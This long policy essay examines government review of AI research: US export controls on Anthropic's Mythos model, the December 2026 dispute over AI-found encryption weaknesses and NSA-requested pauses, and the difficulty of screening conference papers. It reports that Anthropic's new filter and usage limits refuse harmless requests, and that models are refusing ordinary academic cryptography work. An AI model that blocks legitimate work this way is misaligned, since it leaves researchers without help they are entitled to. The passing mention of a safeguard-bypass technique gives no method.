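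By then, Stamos had organised a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. More than 100 security experts and executives signed it on 14 June. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that they accepted that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that it was uniquely good. They argued that Chinese models were only months behind, and that taking the best tools from defenders without a good reason was dangerous. They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for judging AI risks. Many of the signatories used such models in their own work, so they had relevant experience but also stood to lose from the controls.

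The controls lasted 18 days. The government allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It is hard to say how much the letter contributed. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, and Lutnick credited its work with "significant progress".

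OpenAI complied without a formal order. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It objected to the lack of a statute, public rules or a clear way to challenge decisions in court.

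The legal basis for the June letter was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that using a model counts as exporting it, and that the exclusion for published software gives Anthropic a plausible defense. The second argument looks weaker to an outsider, since customers received answers and never the software. It also oddly implies that a developer that had put its weights online before the letter came might have escaped the controls, although nobody could have recalled the model afterwards. Anthropic complied, and its dispute ended before a court could rule on either argument.

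Officials finished the framework by early August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique, asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for the text. On 30 October the government told the group that it would release none of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) uses the court papers to list the records, which include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI laboratories which partners could have early access. The government cited national security,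 confidential business information and privileged advice, among other grounds. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those grounds.

Models were easier to restrict in practice as well as in law, because the government could cut off every user within hours by sending one letter to one company.

### When review held and when it failed

The voluntary schemes lasted longest. American journals withheld fission papers until the war ended, and the NSA was still receiving cryptography manuscripts in 1989, while the injunction against *The Progressive* lasted about six months. This comparison is biased in favor of voluntary review, because a compulsory order usually becomes famous only when somebody fights it, and thousands of inventors obeyed secrecy orders without any publicity.

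A scheme's success seems to have depended more on how many of the relevant people it covered than on whether it was compulsory. Szilard's voluntary scheme failed in 1939 because of one French team, and a federal injunction failed forty years later because of one programmer. Covering everyone is easier in a small field. Wallerstein pointed out that in 1982 cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject because it made and broke codes itself, and it rarely found a paper that raised concerns. He warned that other sciences lacked these advantages.

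Machine learning certainly lacks the first of them. If reviewers had objected to 2 in every 46 of the roughly 1,900 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020, they would have had about 83 disputes to settle from one conference. That rate is a guess, because a sample of 46 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 15%, and AI papers may be quite different from those in the sample.

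Researchers also cooperated more readily when they could see the reason for secrecy. The physicists of 1940, some of them refugees from Hitler, understood it without a classified briefing. Davida and Anthropic each received an order without a proper explanation, and both orders ended within months. The biosecurity board explained its reasons publicly, but its advice still failed because the government had no way to get the withheld details to the scientists who needed them.

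There are too few cases to show which of these conditions matters most. The main cases come from three fields, none involved an AI paper, and the conditions tend to occur together. In 1940, for example, the field was small, its members feared the same enemy, authors kept credit for their work, and the government soon hired nearly everyone in the field, so nobody can tell which of these conditions the scheme needed.

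Researchers' compliance is also an imperfect measure of security. The fission papers stayed out of print, but Soviet spies obtained far more from inside the bomb project than they would have learned from any journal. *The Progressive* and both bird flu teams published, and nobody has traced a weapon or an outbreak to their articles. That is mildly reassuring, but a state that learned something useful from them would have had no reason to admit it.

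## The 2026 dispute over AI research on encryption

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said they would not publish their methods. They had told the US government first and consulted officials about what to reveal and when. Critics soon warned that the NSA could use such discoveries to gain control over independent research on encryption. By 8 December the agency and the companies had confirmed only part of the story, and the rest came from unnamed sources.

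Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many websites and cryptocurrencies, relies on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, although nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for signing data, rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

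### The results Anthropic published

In July 2026 Anthropic openly published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard but that nobody was using. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had recovered the equivalent of two secret keys. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that this took a few hours on one server, and that another team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 independently attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method. Anthropic also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, a standard cipher, but the attack needs about 4 × 10³¹ chosen messages and does not work on the full cipher.

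Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, stressed in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that HAWK was only a proposal and that the attack did not apply to Falcon, a related scheme that is closer to becoming a standard. Publishing the result was easy to defend because HAWK's designers could repair or abandon the scheme before anyone depended on it.

Anthropic's next results concerned standards already in use. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours in November, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an internal research version of its Claude model. One paper described new ways for a future quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three supported the security of lattice-based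 encryption. Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning.

The proposed attack is far too slow to use. A new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, calculated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second since the universe began would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. The panel called the attack "galactic", computer scientists' term for an algorithm that is better in theory but needs too much computation to run. It found no new way for ordinary computers to break widely used lattice encryption, and no quantum improvement against lattices with less internal structure than those in the two standards.

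The papers therefore changed expectations about future security more than they affected present security. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of both standards over the long run. That matters for data that must stay secret for decades. The panel expected other researchers to make the attack more efficient but was unsure whether they could ever make it practical. It still advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, to choose the highest security level their systems support, and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics.

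### The warning and the withheld weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems. The agency and two other US cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

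Eight companies publicly supported the faster move: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and said it posed no immediate threat.

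At first it was unclear whether the American officials meant the lattice papers. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI clarified in a joint statement that the officials meant unrelated weaknesses, which the two companies' researchers had separately found while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported to the government. These weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

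The two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both planned to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedules.

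| | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two newer standards | Unnamed encryption already in use |
| Practical danger | None at present | No immediate threat, according to the companies and officials |
| What the public can read | The papers and their proofs | General statements and advice |

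Outsiders quickly guessed at what the companies were withholding. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved for its own use, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The agency accepted larger versions of some established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not call any of the methods broken in the guidance. But the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, inferred that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the attack would run on an ordinary computer.

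Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. On 7 December, The New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. Neither Prince's advice nor the newspaper's report establishes what the companies found, and Valsorda thought RSA might still be adequate for a while. The guesses show how hard it is to give useful advice without revealing something about the secret. Just as a Soviet physicist had learned from missing papers that America was working on a bomb, Valsorda could learn something about the findings from a list of recommended algorithms.

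The warning had effects even though it gave no technical details. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. Hours after the NSA's announcement, the contents of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year were moved to more secure address formats. Defenders could act because they already had replacements for the suspect encryption, although they could not judge for themselves how urgent the danger was.

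### Reports of pauses and new rules

Most of what is known about the government's private requests comes from unnamed sources. VandeHei reports that the administration had been talking to AI companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The administration asked for a pause, though it was unclear whether every company agreed.

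The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused potential breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. The next day, according to a chronology in Grubbs's *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the agency wanted any remaining work confined to small teams cooperating with it.

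On 6 December Reuters reported that Google had paused too, citing two people familiar with the matter. The report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, dated the pause to November. One of the sources said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Both said the NSA had shown AI companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency an early look at significant findings and restrict what customers could do.

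| Measure | What it limits | Public evidence on 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding methods | Publication | The companies' joint statement |
| Pausing research | Discovery itself | Unnamed sources, for three companies |
| Requiring security clearances | Who may do sensitive work | Unnamed sources |
| Giving the NSA a first look | Who learns of a finding first | Unnamed sources |
| Restricting customers | What people may ask a model to do | Company announcements; unnamed sources for an NSA rule |

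Only the decision to withhold methods is purely about publication. A pause in research is more drastic because it prevents results, leaving a reviewer nothing to assess. A first look at findings is closer to prepublication review. If compulsory, it would go further than the 1981 scheme for cryptography papers, which let authors ignore the NSA's advice. But a first look would not necessarily let the agency suppress a finding, and the sources did not say whether it also wanted that power.

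Reuters could not establish whether the draft rules would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. It noted that the government has rarely required clearances for theoretical science. Such a requirement would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the 1990s, when Bernstein and others challenged the export rules.

### The developments of 8 December

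The NSA responded to these reports on 8 December with a statement denying that it was slowing technology down. In the statement, quoted in Lotz's *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026), the agency said it was working with the laboratories to protect their models, research and staff from foreign intelligence services, while advancing research that helped national security. It did not immediately answer a request for further comment, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

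The NSA's statement is a weaker denial than it may appear. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Officials could have requested a pause in one field and still believed they were not slowing AI as a whole. The statement also left open whether the NSA was considering the rules Reuters had described.

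Anthropic introduced new limits on how customers can use Claude at about the same time. Grubbs quotes its revised policy, which prohibits using Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used encryption, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The limits apply to all customers, including security specialists Anthropic has verified. Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptography code. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards might also block permitted work, including the design of new encryption and some research in number theory.

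Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but it could still affect a large share of the work of cryptographers, the people most likely to encounter the restriction. If cryptographers accounted for 0.01% of sessions, for example, the safeguards could affect up to 60% of their sessions.

### Arguments for government authority

In a podcast that aired on 6 December, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defended the government's role. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said encryption was a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. He thought officials were right to decide how such work should proceed and "who sees what when".

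Intelligence agencies know things that an AI company does not, possibly including which foreign services are collecting encrypted messages and which government systems would be hardest to replace. VandeHei, who considers the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking", argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test leading models and handle an encryption emergency. A company that published a serious weakness without consulting the NSA could make an irreversible mistake.

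The government has a strong interest, but it is not a neutral judge. Because the NSA spies as well as defends, a weakness can be a danger to one part of the agency and an opportunity for another. If the NSA saw every finding first, it might be tempted to delay a warning while it used the weakness to read foreign messages. This case gives some evidence against that suspicion, since VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. But private talks had been under way since the summer, and the public cannot tell how much of that time was necessary.

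Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed on 8 December that governments and national laboratories might keep some dangerous AI capabilities to themselves, including the ability to break encryption. He also called for compulsory government testing of advanced models and for cloud providers to verify their customers. These measures would restrict far more than papers, because they would determine who could use the tools that produce the findings.

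The main difficulty with Smith's proposal is that many of the people who must repair or replace weak encryption work outside government. Anthropic and OpenAI said they test their models' code-breaking ability to learn what a model can do before they release it. A rule that kept such work inside government could prevent a developer from checking its own product. Compulsory government testing would partly solve that problem, but the developer would then depend on officials to share their findings.

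The fear of Chinese theft is another reason for a pause, since spies cannot steal results that nobody has produced, but a pause would also keep defenders from preparing for those results. Stronger security at the laboratories would protect the research without stopping it, and the NSA said on 8 December that it was helping to provide that security. Neither the agency nor the companies have shown publicly how well the laboratories can resist a major state, so it is unclear whether security alone is enough.

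### Arguments against restriction and secrecy

Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, supported care in disclosing discoveries but opposed slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Many of the other arguments depend on this distinction. She welcomed closer cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepted that defenders may need time before a weakness becomes public. But she argued that people can trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

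Under her distinction, it is acceptable to withhold a method for a limited time but not to pause research generally. The companies' position is less consistent. In their joint statement, they cited her argument that slowing research would not stop adversaries, but in the same paragraph they announced safeguards that would stop customers from doing some of that research. They could answer that a customer who finds a weakness may not report it responsibly. That is a reason to check who the customers are, but Anthropic's new limits also apply to security specialists it has already verified.

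Goldwasser's article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and could benefit if organisations bought more cryptography. But readers can check her argument about adversaries without trusting her motives. The HAWK case supports it, because two teams using different companies' models independently attacked the same scheme.

It is harder to judge whether anyone outside the companies will soon rediscover the withheld weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they found weaknesses separately, but not whether they found the same ones. If they did, other capable laboratories may soon find them too. If they found different ones, there is less reason to expect rediscovery, but this suggests that more weaknesses may remain to be found.

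*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Supporters of secrecy can reply that they need only a delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that five other laboratories could find a weakness, each with a 10% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 23% over six months (1 − 0.9^2.5) and about 88% over four years (1 − 0.9^20). On those figures, the secret would probably last until Anthropic and OpenAI finish protecting their own systems in mid-2027, but probably not until 2030, the deadline for US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange.

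Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, makes the most detailed case against restricting AI tools. He calls the safety concerns legitimate but fears that restrictions would be catastrophic for public research on encryption. He argues that in the short term they would hinder the engineers who must understand a new weakness, find the systems it affects and design replacements. Large companies might negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers could not get. Over time, some American cryptographers might move to Europe or join AI companies to do secret work, and the best foreign students might study elsewhere.

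Most of these are predictions, and Grubbs wrote within days of the first reports. His direct evidence is that colleagues have told him models are refusing ordinary academic work the models would have helped with a few weeks earlier. This evidence supports his short-term argument better than his warning about emigration. Emigration would depend on how long the limits lasted and whether foreign companies adopted similar ones. Researchers could also turn to open-weight models, although these may be less capable.

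Grubbs also distrusts the NSA's motives. He argues that it has tried at various points over half a century to restrain independent cryptography, and could now succeed in the name of AI safety. Castro offers two cases in which he thinks government involvement made encryption weaker:

- In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan.
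- In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken encryption, including by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

In both cases the government wanted easier access to other people's messages. Neither case involved withholding a newly discovered weakness until people could protect themselves, so they do not show that publishing the 2026 findings would be safe. They are better evidence about trust, and Blaze's discovery also shows what a country can lose if outsiders cannot examine the government's own proposals.

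Christopher Soghoian, a technologist, objects mainly to secrecy about which encryption is weak. In *Silence at NIST, panic on X*, published by Freedom of the Press Foundation on 7 December, he complained that officials would not name the affected systems and that the experts who could explain were staying quiet. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, had issued only one statement. He observed that the NSA had become the most useful source of technical information, even though much of the cryptography community regards it as a malicious actor.

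Officials can reasonably answer part of his complaint by pointing out that naming a weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look and might help them find the weakness much sooner. But organisations with limited money need to know which systems to replace first. If experts can already guess which algorithm is weak from the NSA's guidance, continued official silence may do little to slow capable attackers while leaving ordinary users confused.

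The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Altman, Goldwasser, Grubbs and Castro all treat AI's ability to find weaknesses as real and important. The companies, the NSA and Goldwasser want organisations to start preparing now for stronger encryption, and Castro wants a faster transition too. Goldwasser and Castro also support responsible disclosure, which can include a delay. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the government should limit the research itself and whether the NSA should have special access to the results.

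### A review run by researchers

The Cryptography Incident Review Group offers an alternative to review by an intelligence agency. Its 21 members come from universities, research institutes and companies in several countries and serve in a personal capacity. They include Green, Dan Boneh of Stanford and Yael Tauman Kalai of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group says it advises on disclosing a break in encryption, communicating with the people affected and planning for resilience.

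The group became public on 29 November, the day before Anthropic released the lattice papers. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, drew attention to the group online but said it was independent of the company. When Otto wrote, the group had not said how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

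Anthropic gave the group and the US government access to the lattice results before publication. The group then issued a statement, which it described as an initial assessment, explaining what the papers did and did not threaten. The statement provided a judgement by named experts who had seen the work, which the rumours had lacked. This review also improved on Salesforce's private consultation with the Partnership on AI in 2019, because the reviewers could publish their own conclusions.

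The lattice papers were a fairly easy test for the group, though. Their attack was impractical, so the group did not have to advise a company to withhold a profitable or prestigious result that could cause immediate harm. Its first statement covered only those papers. In their joint statement about the withheld weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned consulting the government but did not mention the group, and neither company has said publicly whether it showed the members those findings.

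Independence is also harder to establish than personal capacity. Several members study lattices, which qualifies them to judge the results but gives them a professional interest in the field. One lists an affiliation with Duality, the company Goldwasser co-founded, and another with IBM Research. None lists an affiliation in China, so the group may have less influence if a Chinese laboratory makes a similar discovery. Published rules on conflicts of interest would help, as would an agreement requiring companies to show the group dangerous findings as well as reassuring ones.

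### How far the case resembles other AI research

Encryption is better suited to restraint than most fields, partly because very few organisations seem able to make the discoveries, at least for now. If the anonymous reports are right, the government could pause much of the leading work by speaking to three companies. It would have no similar way to reach the thousands of university and company researchers who publish papers on machine learning.

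That advantage may not last. The companies used unreleased models, but the team that independently attacked HAWK used GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had already released. Anthropic and OpenAI also acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are advancing. As models with similar abilities spread, a review that depends on three companies cooperating will cover a smaller share of the people who can find weaknesses.

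The second feature is that defenders can apply the remedy without knowing the secret. A software developer usually needs to know where a flaw is before repairing it, but a bank can replace its encryption without learning how somebody might break the old version. A general warning therefore gives defenders much of what they need and gives attackers less than a full paper would. A paper on cheaper training methods or more persuasive chatbots has no comparable remedy, so a warning in place of the paper would not tell anyone what to replace.

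Even for encryption, the remedy is slow and incomplete. Some devices check their own software with algorithms built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that owners may have to replace the equipment. Adversaries are also storing encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and moving to better encryption cannot protect the copies they already have. The companies' plan to finish that move in 2027 is therefore a poor guide to when publication would be harmless for everyone else.

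Yet the weaknesses were found using AI models whose abilities extend well beyond cryptography. A reviewer who saw only encryption papers would miss earlier work on mathematical reasoning that helped make those models capable. Reviewing that work too would catch many more possible dangers, but it would also cover much of ordinary AI research.

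## How disagreement among researchers affects a government review

A government can stop a company's work with one letter, but it needs cooperation from researchers and publishers to review papers before publication. Authors must recognise risky work and submit it, experts must judge it, and journals and preprint servers must wait for the result. A researcher who opposes the review can refuse at any of these points or publish in another country.

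How a government review can win an opponent's cooperation depends on why that person objects. Whittlestone and Ovadya attribute most disagreement about openness to different beliefs about the risks, whether withholding works, and how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive. They think only some people value openness enough to reject any restriction on principle. This is a hypothesis, but it helps explain why evidence of danger may not be enough. Researchers who doubt that withholding works may agree that a paper is dangerous and still not submit it, because they expect another group to publish the result anyway. A plan for using the delay to build a defence might persuade them.

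A researcher who fears that secrecy concentrates power may care more about who decides what gets published. Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that well-established institutions would reduce this fear by giving decisions legitimacy and stopping laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

### Where a review depends on cooperation

An author is usually the first person to judge whether a paper needs review. A researcher who believes that AI papers almost never help attackers may not consider the question, so reviewers would miss papers from authors who saw no danger as well as from those who refused to submit. Penalties might deter refusal but would do little about authors who saw no danger. Anxious authors might submit a lot of harmless work. The papers submitted would then reflect their authors' opinions as much as the real danger. A government could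 avoid this by requiring authors to submit everything, but its reviewers would then have to find a few dangerous papers among tens of thousands.

Conferences have trouble finding reviewers even for work that few people object to. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, most of them from its lists of top reviewers in past years, to assess proposals for its 2026 workshops, and recruited 353, or 35%. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions to AI conferences have grown exponentially while the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly.

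Disagreement would make reviewers harder to recruit and change who accepts. Suppose a field splits evenly over a government review, and half of the review's supporters but only a tenth of its opponents agree to serve. Five-sixths of the reviewers would then be supporters. They might judge every paper fairly, but opponents would have a reason to distrust the results.

Reviewers may also fear exposure. While ICLR (2026) was reviewing papers, a malicious user exploited a flaw in the conference's reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. The organisers immediately received reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, and had to reset the review scores. A website that held dangerous manuscripts would be a more valuable target, and its reviewers would face pressure from colleagues who thought the system illegitimate.

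Secrecy rules could exclude people who are willing to help. A source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if officials classified it (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world. Under the NSA's draft rules, these companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for American staff.

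Journals and conferences rely on volunteers, so they cannot easily impose a rule that many of them reject. NeurIPS apologised for a 2026 conference policy that had seemed to limit who could take part, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It said it had never intended to go beyond its "mandatory compliance obligations". This suggests that a conference would obey a binding order but might not adopt anything stricter by choice. Officials would also need preprint servers to wait before posting papers.

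Authors who object can reach an audience abroad without emigrating. NeurIPS placed 76 of its 102 workshops for 2026 in Sydney and Paris, and the other 26 in Atlanta. American law would still bind an American who presented in Paris, but it might not bind a foreign colleague who had the same result.

### When some groups stay outside

A review could become much weaker if even a few research groups stay out of it. Suppose ten groups could each make the same dangerous finding, and each has an independent 20% chance of making it in a given year. If all ten take part, the reviewers will see the finding whoever makes it. If two stay out, the chance that at least one of them makes it within a year is 36% (1 − 0.8²). If five stay out, the chance is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

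If three of the five outsiders are foreign laboratories beyond the government's reach and two are domestic groups that object to the review, persuading both domestic groups lowers the chance that an outsider makes the finding from 67% to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Domestic agreement would therefore help a good deal, but the chance would still be about even.

These figures may overstate the danger, because a group outside the review might still decide to withhold what it finds. Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld their methods of attacking encryption, although no law required them to. But the figures also assume independence, which probably makes them too low in the cases that matter most. Groups often work with similar models and ideas, so once one group has submitted a dangerous finding, the others are more likely to be close to it than they were at the start of the year.

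### Finding ten papers in twenty thousand

If submission were compulsory, fewer papers would go unsubmitted, but reviewers would have many more to screen. Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers submit 20,000 papers, 10 of them dangerous, and that a screen correctly classifies 95% of the dangerous papers and 95% of the harmless ones. On average, it catches nine or ten of the dangerous papers (0.95 × 10 = 9.5) and flags about 1,000 harmless ones (0.05 × 19,990), so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged papers is dangerous. There is also a 40% chance that the screen misses at least one dangerous paper (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

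A single conference now receives about that many papers. The table uses figures from ICLR, ICML (2026) and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and applies the invented 5% error rate to each.

| Conference | Papers submitted | Harmless papers the screen would flag |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | About 980 |
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | About 1,080 |
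| ICML 2026 (main track) | 24,661 | About 1,230 |

Adding the three together would count some papers more than once, since authors often resubmit rejected work. Still, submissions have risen steeply, and NeurIPS received only 9,467 in 2020. ICLR said that rapid growth "has begun to strain the review system" when it explained its new limits on submissions. For 2027, it allows each author at most 20 papers, or one if the author has never published at a major AI conference. A government that reviewed all AI research could not copy this solution without limiting how much researchers may publish.

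People would have to check the flagged papers. If three experts read each of the roughly 1,000 papers in the example, they would write about 3,000 assessments. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote an average of 4.2 reviews each in 2026, and at that rate the government would need about 720 experts. If 35% of those invited accepted, as for the NeurIPS workshops, officials would have to invite about 2,100 people. If opposition to the review halved the acceptance rate, they would have to invite about 4,200. Few fields have that many people who understand both the methods and the threat.

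Checking whether a cited paper exists is much easier than judging whether a new training method will help an attacker, but it still took ICLR a lot of work. In 2026 the conference used an automated system to look for references to papers that did not exist. The system raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each paper with flagged references, and authors could appeal against a rejection. The organisers could settle a doubtful case by looking for the cited paper, but a security reviewer has no similar way to look up whether a method will help an attacker.

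Requiring two screens to flag a paper would reduce the work. ICLR did something similar when it looked for AI-written reviews, alerting organisers only when two detectors both flagged a review. If the two screens made independent errors, they would both flag only about 50 harmless papers in the example (0.05² × 19,990) and still catch about nine dangerous ones (0.95² × 10). In practice, they would probably make many of the same mistakes, because papers that are hard for one to classify would often be hard for the other.

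The example also assumes that everyone agrees which ten papers are dangerous. Someone who worries about faster progress across the whole field might count 200. By that count, 16% of the papers the same screen flagged (190 of 1,180) would be dangerous, instead of 1%. Researchers could not agree on how to measure the screen's accuracy, because some would count a flag as correct when others considered it a false alarm. Each delay an author considered pointless would also give that author a new reason to oppose the system.

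### The Partnership on AI's simulated panel

A small experiment gives some idea of what researchers might agree on. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes a dinner that the Partnership on AI and OpenAI hosted in early March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether it should publish a hypothetical advance that others might misuse, including the paper, code, training data and finished model. Different groups considered breakthroughs in generating video, finding software flaws automatically, and conversation and reading comprehension. One of the Partnership's working groups later ran the same exercise.

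The participants raised many of the same considerations. They asked how likely and serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, and whether it would come from central institutions or individuals. They also asked how well anyone could limit the harm, what the world would lose through delay, and whether the good uses could be separated from the bad ones. They considered whether a different research design or publication plan would improve the balance of benefit and harm.

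Other laboratories may be making similar progress, so one group's decision to withhold a result may delay it by only a few months or years. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggested that reviewers, who probably cannot prevent publication altogether, consider how long to delay it and what defenders could do in the meantime. A panel would need to estimate how much notice defenders require and whether a few central organisations could protect everyone else. Several participants doubted that a company could keep a large project quiet even for that long. They said news leaks sometimes force an organisation to decide about publication before it is ready.

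Many participants preferred to consider misuse at the start of a project, when researchers can still change the design or choose another topic. Whittlestone and Ovadya make a similar suggestion and point to medical and behavioural research, where boards assess risks to human subjects before a study begins. They accept that this is difficult in AI, because researchers often develop general abilities with many uses.

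After the dinner, the hosts surveyed 20 AI researchers. One sizeable group thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, another that review before publication might be useful, and a third that researchers should share sensitive work within trusted groups. But there was a consensus that if the field did restrict publication, everyone should follow the same standards.

That result suggests that researchers can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about how often to use it. The evidence is weak. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific, and the guests had accepted an invitation to discuss the subject. They also do not report what the panels decided, so it is unclear whether people who asked the same questions reached the same answers. The panel also belonged to an imaginary company, and researchers might reject a government standard that they would accept from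 their own profession.

### Whether a government needs researchers to agree

The dispute over encryption suggests a government can restrict important research without first persuading the thousands of academics in the field. Reuters' sources say three companies paused work at the NSA's request. VandeHei reports that the agency also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

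Officials can bind a few companies through contracts, security clearances, export licences or the threat of an order. Employees who disagree with their company's decision usually have to accept it or resign. If the most dangerous work requires an unreleased model and very large amounts of computing power, the opinions of university researchers who have neither may make little difference.

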